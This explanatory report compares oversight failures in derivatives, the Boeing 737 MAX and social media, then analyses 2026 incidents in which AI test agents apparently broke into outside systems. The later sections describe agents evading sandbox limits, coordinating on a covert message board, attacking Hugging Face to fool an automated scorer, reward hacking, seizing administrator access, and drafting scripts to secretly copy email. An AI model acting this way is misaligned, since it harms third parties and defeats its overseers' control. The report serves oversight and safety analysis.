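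Within hours, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt publicly opposed her. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes notes of a meeting the month before, at which Greenspan reportedly conceded that the law contained contradictions but didn't want to resolve them in a way that would damage the financial system. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats an account of a phone call in which Lawrence Summers of the Treasury told Born that 13 bankers in his office predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

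Her opponents did have a legal argument. The law required futures to trade on an exchange, so a private swap might be void if a court decided it was a future. They said merely raising the question put existing contracts in doubt. The industry also objected, in comment letters such as the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

Born believed she already had the authority she needed. In *Regulatory Responses to Risks in the OTC Derivatives Market* (1998), she said the CFTC had jurisdiction over most futures and options, whether or not they traded on an exchange. Her opponents therefore set out to remove that authority. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), she warned a House committee that a bill before it would stop the CFTC from acting even in an emergency. Six days later she made the same objection to a Treasury proposal in the Senate.

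That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost most of its money, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a $3.6 billion rescue by private banks and securities firms. Born pointed out in an October speech that the episode had raised most of the issues in her concept release, including hidden positions and excessive borrowing. Congress froze the CFTC's work on the subject that month. She left office in 1999. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most private derivatives between large professional parties from the CFTC's control and barred the SEC from regulating many of the rest.

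Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance group AIG sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower fails to repay, on roughly $80 billion of mainly mortgage-related securities. Because the law didn't treat these contracts as insurance, AIG didn't have to hold reserves against them as an insurer would. When the securities lost value, buyers demanded collateral that AIG couldn't supply, and the US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to keep the company from failing.

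Congress appointed a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which published its report in January 2011. The six members chosen by Democrats concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and called the 2000 law a "key turning point". They also named regulators that hadn't used their powers. The Federal Reserve could have banned abusive mortgage lending under a 1994 law but did little with that power until 2008, and the Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over all of AIG.

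Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, wrote that the majority put too much weight on American deregulation. They listed ten causes, beginning with a worldwide surplus of cheap credit, and pointed out that countries with different financial rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy for pushing lenders towards risky borrowers.

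The international comparison in the three-member dissent makes it hard to argue that one American law caused the crisis. Wallison's explanation is less convincing, since many of the worst loans came from lenders that federal housing targets didn't cover. But the question about derivatives is narrower than who caused the housing bubble, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers allows a fairly direct comparison between centrally cleared and private contracts. Lehman had interest-rate swaps with a notional value of about $9 trillion at LCH.Clearnet, a London clearing house that some dealers used voluntarily. LCH.Clearnet closed them out within weeks and used Lehman's own deposits to cover the losses. AIG, whose private contracts had required much less collateral at the start, needed public money the same month Lehman collapsed.

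This is good evidence that the rules around a derivative can matter more than the derivative itself. It isn't conclusive, because interest-rate swaps are easier to value than swaps on mortgage securities, and a clearing house might have mispriced what AIG was selling. Born also might not have prevented the disaster, because she had proposed no rules and credit default swaps were still a small market in 1998. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed twelve years after the concept release, required standard swaps to go through clearing houses.

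Of the four cases, derivatives also come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The industry openly lobbied for an exemption and got it, and the public suffered harm that someone had described beforehand. But sincere belief also contributed. Greenspan had long argued that banks would watch one another's risks better than officials could, and he told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in this view.

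### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those on older 737s and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors so airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training. It therefore added software called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

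The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. A Lion Air crash off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 killed 157.

Boeing had warnings years earlier. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could endanger the aircraft.

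Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't learn enough to object. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees certify much of an aircraft on its behalf, and at Boeing it had only a few dozen staff to oversee some 1,500 of them. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training didn't know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

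Delegation was a component cause of the crashes, in Rothman's sense, along with a commercial reason to hide a change and a design with no backup. It was not enough to cause them by itself. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, yet American airlines had almost no passenger deaths in the ten years before 2018. European regulators also rely heavily on manufacturers' engineers, and they accepted the American approval of the MAX in 2017.

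After the first crash, the FAA had the information and the power to stop a second. Its specialists estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, Europe on 12 March 2019, and the United States on 13 March.

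The technical fault was easy to fix. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker already had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, its version also compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Congress tightened control over company certifiers that December and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The fixes required no new science, so this case supports the institutional view more clearly than the others do.

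Aviation also has unusual advantages. Every crash makes the news, flight recorders preserve evidence, and independent investigators publish what they find. Airliners need a valid certificate and an airport to fly, so a regulator can ground a whole fleet in a day.

### Facebook and American law

Social media is the hardest of the four to assess because people disagree about both the harm and its cause. The usual institutional explanation begins with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Someone defamed in a post can sue its author but usually not the platform. Congress passed the law eight years before Facebook was founded, because it wanted websites to remove offensive material without becoming liable for everything they missed. Regulators could still enforce privacy, consumer and competition law.

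They used those powers late and with limited effect. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of making public some information it had told users was private, and an order that took effect in 2012 banned further deception and required regular audits. While that order was in force, a quiz app collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC responded in 2019 with a new order and a $5 billion penalty, about 7% of the company's revenue that year. Enforcement of that settlement is now in dispute. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta (formerly Facebook) argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

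Regulators lost more clearly under competition law. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and allowed both. It sued only in December 2020, claiming that the company had bought its rivals to protect a monopoly. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, after a six-week trial, that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly, because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the law the FTC used allows a court to stop only a current or imminent violation, whatever power the company held before.

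The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal the Meta antitrust decision (ClickOnDetroit, *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision*). It argues that the judge should have assessed the market as it was when the FTC sued, not at the time of the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). It was still pressing the case in October (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

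Both sides of the AI dispute can use this outcome. If the FTC is right about the law, it may have lost the case by waiting too long, which would be an institutional failure. But if the judge is right about the market, a new competitor limited Meta's power when the regulator had not. The early decisions also look worse now than they did in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue. This is another example of Collingridge's dilemma, but here the market also changed during the litigation.

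State governments have had more success with ordinary consumer law. They sued over the design of Facebook and Instagram and over what Meta told the public about the risks to children, which avoided most of the difficulty with Section 230. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion in some circumstances, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*. For the first five years, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

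Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, counts 47 state attorneys general in the dispute rather than 29. He also reports a complaint that the states obtained concessions that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them. If the complaint is right, some of the apparently weak oversight of social media is a deliberate protection of speech, and people who value that protection wouldn't want the oversight strengthened there.

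### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union has given its regulators more authority through the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The Commission imposed its first fine in December 2025, after a two-year investigation. It fined X €120 million because its blue checkmarks misled users about who had verified accounts, its record of advertisements was inadequate, and it kept public data from researchers. TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash* reports that TikTok avoided a penalty by promising to improve its own advertising record. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, lists only two further fines by July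 2026, both for companies that run shopping sites. Temu was fined €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

Many of the Commission's accusations against social networks have not yet led to penalties. By September 2026 it had made preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 and against Meta and TikTok over addictive features, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission called Meta's own assessment of the risk to young children "incomplete and arbitrary".

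In December 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding about fraud, published as *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Investigators had found millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and users in the EU had seen these billions of times. Some used AI-generated images of public figures, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. Its revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

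Enforcement has also been hard for outsiders to judge. The Commission didn't publish its decision against X, but Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee did. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that, according to the decision, X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each checkmark application. Alaphilippe (2026) praises the investigation in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* but reports that the Commission refused his organisation's request for the decision, partly to protect companies' commercial interests.

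So an authority with large powers has used them slowly, under open pressure from the American government. This slow enforcement fits the institutional view, but it is too early to say whether the law reduces harm, because the most important cases are unfinished.

### How much harm social media did

The most serious harm attributed to a social network occurred in Myanmar. Researchers and activists had warned Facebook since 2013 that its users were spreading hatred of Muslims there. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate, and the company acknowledged in 2018 that it hadn't done enough. Stronger national regulation would not have helped, because military officers ran some of the accounts that spread this hatred.

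The effect on teenagers' mental health is much more disputed. Using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Lewontin's argument about shares of variation implies that the effect could still be large. If nearly every teenager uses social media, or is harmed by their friends' use of it, comparing teenagers with each other will miss most of the harm.

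Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided some of this problem in a 2022 study by using Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges, one group at a time, between 2004 and 2006. Students' reported mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college, compared with students at colleges still waiting for it. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Neither study covers younger teenagers or today's video feeds. A committee of the US National Academies judged in 2023 that existing research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

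The settlement could produce better evidence because its limits on teenagers apply only in the participating states. Florida has refused to join, so researchers may be able to compare the same apps under different rules. The privacy failures are well established, but the harm to children is still too uncertain to assign a main cause.

### How each side chooses its cases

People who hold the institutional view tend to cite banks and Boeing, while people who hold the technology view tend to cite nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Both sides choose cases that are usually explained the way they explain AI risk. Railways, derivatives, the 737 MAX and social media are famous as failures of oversight, so finding weak oversight in all four is very little evidence of how often weak oversight causes harm.

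Suppose that 20 out of 100 technologies caused a disaster, and that regulators were weak for 15 of those 20 and for 60 of the 80 that did no great harm. Regulators were then weak for 75% of the technologies in both groups, so weak regulation made no difference. A book about the disasters would probably still blame weak regulators, because few historians write about the 60 weakly regulated technologies that did no great harm.

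Warnings are open to the same objection. People remember Brooksley Born because a crisis followed, and they forget officials whose warnings came to nothing. Some evidence suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics of regulation claim. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and judged that only four were genuine. However, they took their cases from other writers' complaints, so the study can't show what share of all warnings were wrong.

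The technology view has its own bias, because its supporters rarely mention feared technologies that turned out to be fairly safe, such as early gene splicing. But the historical record is biased against their view. It makes technology look safer than it is, because no historian could have written about a technology that destroyed civilisation.

The lesson also depends on where the history ends. In 1886 American railways looked beyond the control of the states, by 1910 Congress had built a regulator with real authority, and by 1940 that regulator was protecting railways from competition by trucks. A writer could honestly use the railways as an example of technology outpacing government, of successful reform or of regulatory capture.

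This kind of selection is less of a problem for cases that include their own comparison. The drug thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and injured about 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, and the agency counted 17 affected American births. The drug was the same in both countries, so the difference must come mostly from the regulators. Swaps inside and outside a clearing house allow a similar comparison, as do the two versions of MCAS. A larger study could select technologies by a fixed rule, such as every product for which Congress created a new regulator, before anyone looked up what harm they did.

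### The six histories compared

The six histories differ in ways that affect how easily a government could act. A chokepoint, something scarce that every user needs, gives regulators a place to intervene. Private owners can lobby and sue, and government owners can keep secrets. Visible harm creates pressure for rules. But a chokepoint doesn't guarantee a quick response. A few large dealers handled most derivatives, and Congress still waited until after the crash to act. Six cases are too few, and were not chosen randomly, so they can't show which of these features matters most.

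Before release, frontier AI models resemble the Boeing 737 MAX, because a government could inspect each one. Once people can download a model, regulators have no point of control as effective as an aircraft's certificate. Some of the harm would be as obvious as a plane crash, but a gradual loss of ordinary people's influence would be at least as hard to measure as social media's effect on teenagers.

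The last column gives the dates of the first prominent warning, the first serious harm and the first binding rule. Several of them are matters of judgment.

| Technology | Chokepoint | Ownership | Visibility of harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Track, often a single line | Private companies | High for overcharged towns, but refunds were secret | Warning 1869; harm in the 1860s; rules 1871 (Illinois) and 1887 (federal) |
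| Over-the-counter derivatives | A few large dealers | Private banks and insurers | Low until 2008 | Warning 1994; harm 2008; rule 2010 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The regulator's certificate | One private manufacturer | Very high after the crashes | Warning 2012 (inside Boeing); harm 2018; grounding 2019, under existing rules |
| Social media | A few large platforms | Private companies | High in Myanmar, disputed for teenagers | Warning 2013; harm 2017; rules 2017 (German law on illegal posts) and 2023 (EU) |
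| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Governments | Very high after Hiroshima, but near-misses were often secret | Warning 1939; harm 1945; rules 1946 (United States) and 1970 (treaty) |
| Genetic engineering | Research grants, at first | Universities, then also companies | Low, with no known serious accident from early gene splicing | Warning 1974; rule 1976 (for grant-holders) |

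## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had programmed or asked the agents to do this, whereas Boeing's MCAS software pushed the 737 MAX's nose down because engineers had written it to do that. The break-in was the most prominent of several incidents that year in which agents got into outside systems without permission. These incidents belong in the advanced-AI column of the four-cell table, for which there is almost no historical evidence.

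### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

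OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a specific software flaw. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but all could install software from the same internal server. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to persist at hard tasks and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use.

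The trouble began two months earlier, during training and on ordinary office tasks. On 8 May an agent couldn't open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get around the block and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. When OpenAI published its report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised how many signs of trouble the company had missed or failed to act on.

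| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
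| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared server, which they had already taken over | Staff rebuilt the server, closed the flaw they knew about and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not recognise the problem until 19–20 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

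OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Hugging Face later had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express.

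### What the agents were after

Investigators infer the agents' aims from the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which suggests that the agents were trying to pass their test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

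Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had also concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

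Some agents declined to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then joined in after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. The high participation rate fits the worry that copies of one model will tend to comply together. The refusals didn't stop the attack, and a former member of OpenAI's safety staff points out in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that none of the agents reported it to the company.

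### Safeguards, detection and the pause

OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, to measure the most the models could do. It switched off the classifiers, programs that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the commercial versions' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. OpenAI already used programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs, but it did not use them on these tests.

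OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring with hindsight, specifically to catch this kind of behaviour. An alert also has to lead to action, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to any.

Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were probably involved until 20 July, when staff investigating an alert about the company's systems found Hugging Face credentials among the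 agents' files. It disclosed its role a day later.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and The New Indian Express notes that OpenAI made this decision on its own judgement. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

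### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, the software executive Tondapu stresses that both companies described unusual conditions, such as reduced safeguards or misconfigured test environments. Meta also disclosed a hacking incident. According to the former OpenAI employee in DT Next, neither Anthropic nor Meta had noticed its incidents until OpenAI's became public. The New Indian Express reports similar cases at Google DeepMind but gives no details.

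Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention other OpenAI agents, some that communicated through an old wiki website and some that attacked a public software repository. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further instances of worrying behaviour and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In November, it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

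### Negligence

Many security practitioners think the incidents happened because AI companies neglected basic precautions, and the warnings OpenAI missed strongly support this view. The company resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. The op-ed in The New Indian Express blames competition for this kind of haste. Investors have paid for rapid progress, so a laboratory that slows down to build better containment looks imprudent.

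Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, makes a related argument about training. "Humans set the wrong boundaries," she wrote in a post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*, and she argued that the models did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI's findings partly support her. Its staff found training episodes in which agents had earned rewards by reaching places they weren't supposed to, and this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

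Ghosh's argument holds only if somebody knew how to set the right rewards. OpenAI had been trying to prevent this kind of cheating for a decade. Setting the wrong reward through carelessness is an ordinary institutional failure, but better management can't fully solve the problem if nobody knows how to specify the right reward for a very capable agent.

### Familiar risks and extreme tests

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress, think people have read too much into the incident. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Their training had rewarded cheating, and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. The writers compare such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out where it fails. They see no clear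 evidence of dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about what people will deliberately do with AI.

The comparison with test flights is a good reason not to judge the danger of ordinary chatbots by ExploitGym. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because this one damaged a company that had never agreed to take part. Some of the bad behaviour also occurred outside extreme tests, since the first attempt to get around the internet block came from an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet. The argument also depends on safeguards staying in place, but OpenAI expects open-source models to have comparable abilities soon, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave the safeguards out.

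### Most of the steps of a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, sees the same facts as a sign of much worse to come. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at OpenAI, but he was speaking only for himself.

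He argues that rewarding models for high scores during training produces models that pursue high scores by whatever means work, including cheating and lying. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A sufficiently capable model might then treat people's ability to correct it as another obstacle to a high score. According to the introduction to the published lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted takeover would, but lacked two main elements: treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming for complete control.

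Those two elements are a large part of what would define a takeover. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying records of their work, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing system without any ambition to rule it. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This supports Christiano's claim that a narrow goal can lead an agent to acquire power.

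The size of the risk is much less certain. Christiano said he had no quantitative model or comparable class of events from which to calculate it. He called his estimate of roughly 50% subjective, and it applies if companies develop AI as quickly and easily as they can. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, considers the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

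### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the security practitioners and people who fear a takeover. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. But they no longer treat control as a minor difficulty. They think controlling more capable agents will require new research, practical tools for companies, and changes in how companies are run.

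They use "control" to mean restricting and monitoring what an agent can do, whatever its goals, and "alignment" to mean training the agent to have the intended goals. They expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents are dangerous in an unlimited number of ways. Hacking is an urgent problem because agents can do all of it themselves through a computer. Biological and military risks need their own defences.

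Kapoor and Narayanan concede three mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, so they did not expect such rapid progress in hacking.

The first concession affects the central argument of the institutional view, which assumes that AI does harm when someone uses it. Hugging Face was harmed by a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The assumption still holds if a test counts as a use. But hospitals, courts and other cautious adopters, whose slowness was supposed to give society time, had no chance to delay this use.

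Kapoor and Narayanan argue that their expectation of gradual change has held up. They say that agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and that the public reacted strongly even to fairly small harms. Their reading is reasonable for the OpenAI case, where an internal alert would probably have exposed the agents even if Hugging Face had said nothing. The Anthropic and Meta cases are less reassuring, because both companies overlooked their own incidents until OpenAI's prompted them to look.

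### Would a better company have prevented it?

After the attack, OpenAI did something close to testing the two views by keeping the technology the same and improving the institution. It ran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software setup of its commercial products, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If a reduction of that size had applied evenly to the 700 participants, about seven would have remained, and they could hardly have run the large joint projects on the message board. But individual agents made the main breakthroughs in the attack, and unlikely events have many chances to happen when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

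A better-run company would probably have prevented this attack anyway, because it would have stopped after one of the earlier warnings until staff understood what the agents were doing. Regulation could have helped by requiring someone to report and investigate the May episode. But a regulator might still have made a bad decision, as the FAA did when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

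The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are harder to explain as one company's carelessness. Perhaps all these companies face the same pressure to hurry, or perhaps containing such agents is difficult even for competent staff. Evidence from a company that ran similar tests on similar models, and could prove that nothing escaped, would help decide between these explanations. A company's silence would not be enough, because it might not have checked for escapes.

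### Would older software have done it?

The other test is to keep the company the same and change the technology. In the same leaky sandbox, an ordinary program that couldn't find a file would have stopped with an error message. Computer worms have spread beyond their authors' control since the 1980s, but a person wrote the instructions that made them spread.

A closer comparison comes from OpenAI itself, where about a decade ago a game-playing agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing the same thing. The earlier agent harmed nobody because it could only steer a boat. OpenAI also changed a great deal in those ten years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the technology. But changes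 in management can't explain much of the increase in off-limits behaviour within a single training run.

This incident meets both tests, because better containment would probably have prevented the attack, and so would less capable software. Either change alone would have removed nearly all of the harm, so the two shares of blame would add up to nearly 200%. The incident is the clearest real example of weak institutions interacting with advanced AI.

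Whether good containment will keep working is still in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. The events of July offer a little evidence against this view. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server and closed the agents' known route into it, but agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming. However, the staff did not yet understand the problem, and a team that did would probably have done more than repair one server.

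### How much a few self-reported cases can show

The incidents prove that agents can break out of a test environment, cooperate and attack a third party without anyone telling them to, but not how often this happens. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and notices 8, while another has 50 and notices 2. If both publish everything they notice, the second will look four times as safe, although it had five times as many incidents. Likewise, the disclosures after July could mean that agents were behaving worse or that companies had started to check.

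Companies also decide what to publish. The former OpenAI employee writes in DT Next that the company failed to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that it allegedly pressured employees to limit the investigation. OpenAI disputes that it pressured employees.

Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They couldn't run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

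They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings, the best evidence here for the institutional view, comes mainly from OpenAI. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse, such as disabling a hospital's computers. METR wants future investigators to study that question, trace misconduct back to particular training runs, and check whether a company's planned fixes address the cause. It expects such a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

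## How governments have dealt with AI companies since 2025

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company, rather than any government, decided when to stop its tests and when to resume training. Governments may have the power to control AI companies but choose not to use it, as the institutional view implies, or they may be losing that power because they need the companies' products and can't easily get them elsewhere. Since 2025, the US government has punished one leading developer and bargained with several others, while some American states and the European Union have turned to binding law.

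### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under contracts that limit their use. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop those limits and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and kill people without human intervention. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind.

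Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes the gap in those laws in a conversation with Mounk. The government generally needs a warrant to wiretap an American, but it can buy personal data from commercial vendors, and analysing that data doesn't legally count as surveillance. Most people's main protection has been the cost of analysts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one analyst costs $150,000 a year and can follow ten people. Following 330 million Americans would take 33 million analysts and cost about $5 trillion a year. If AI could follow each person for $10 a year, the total would be $3.3 billion, and the same law would protect far fewer people.

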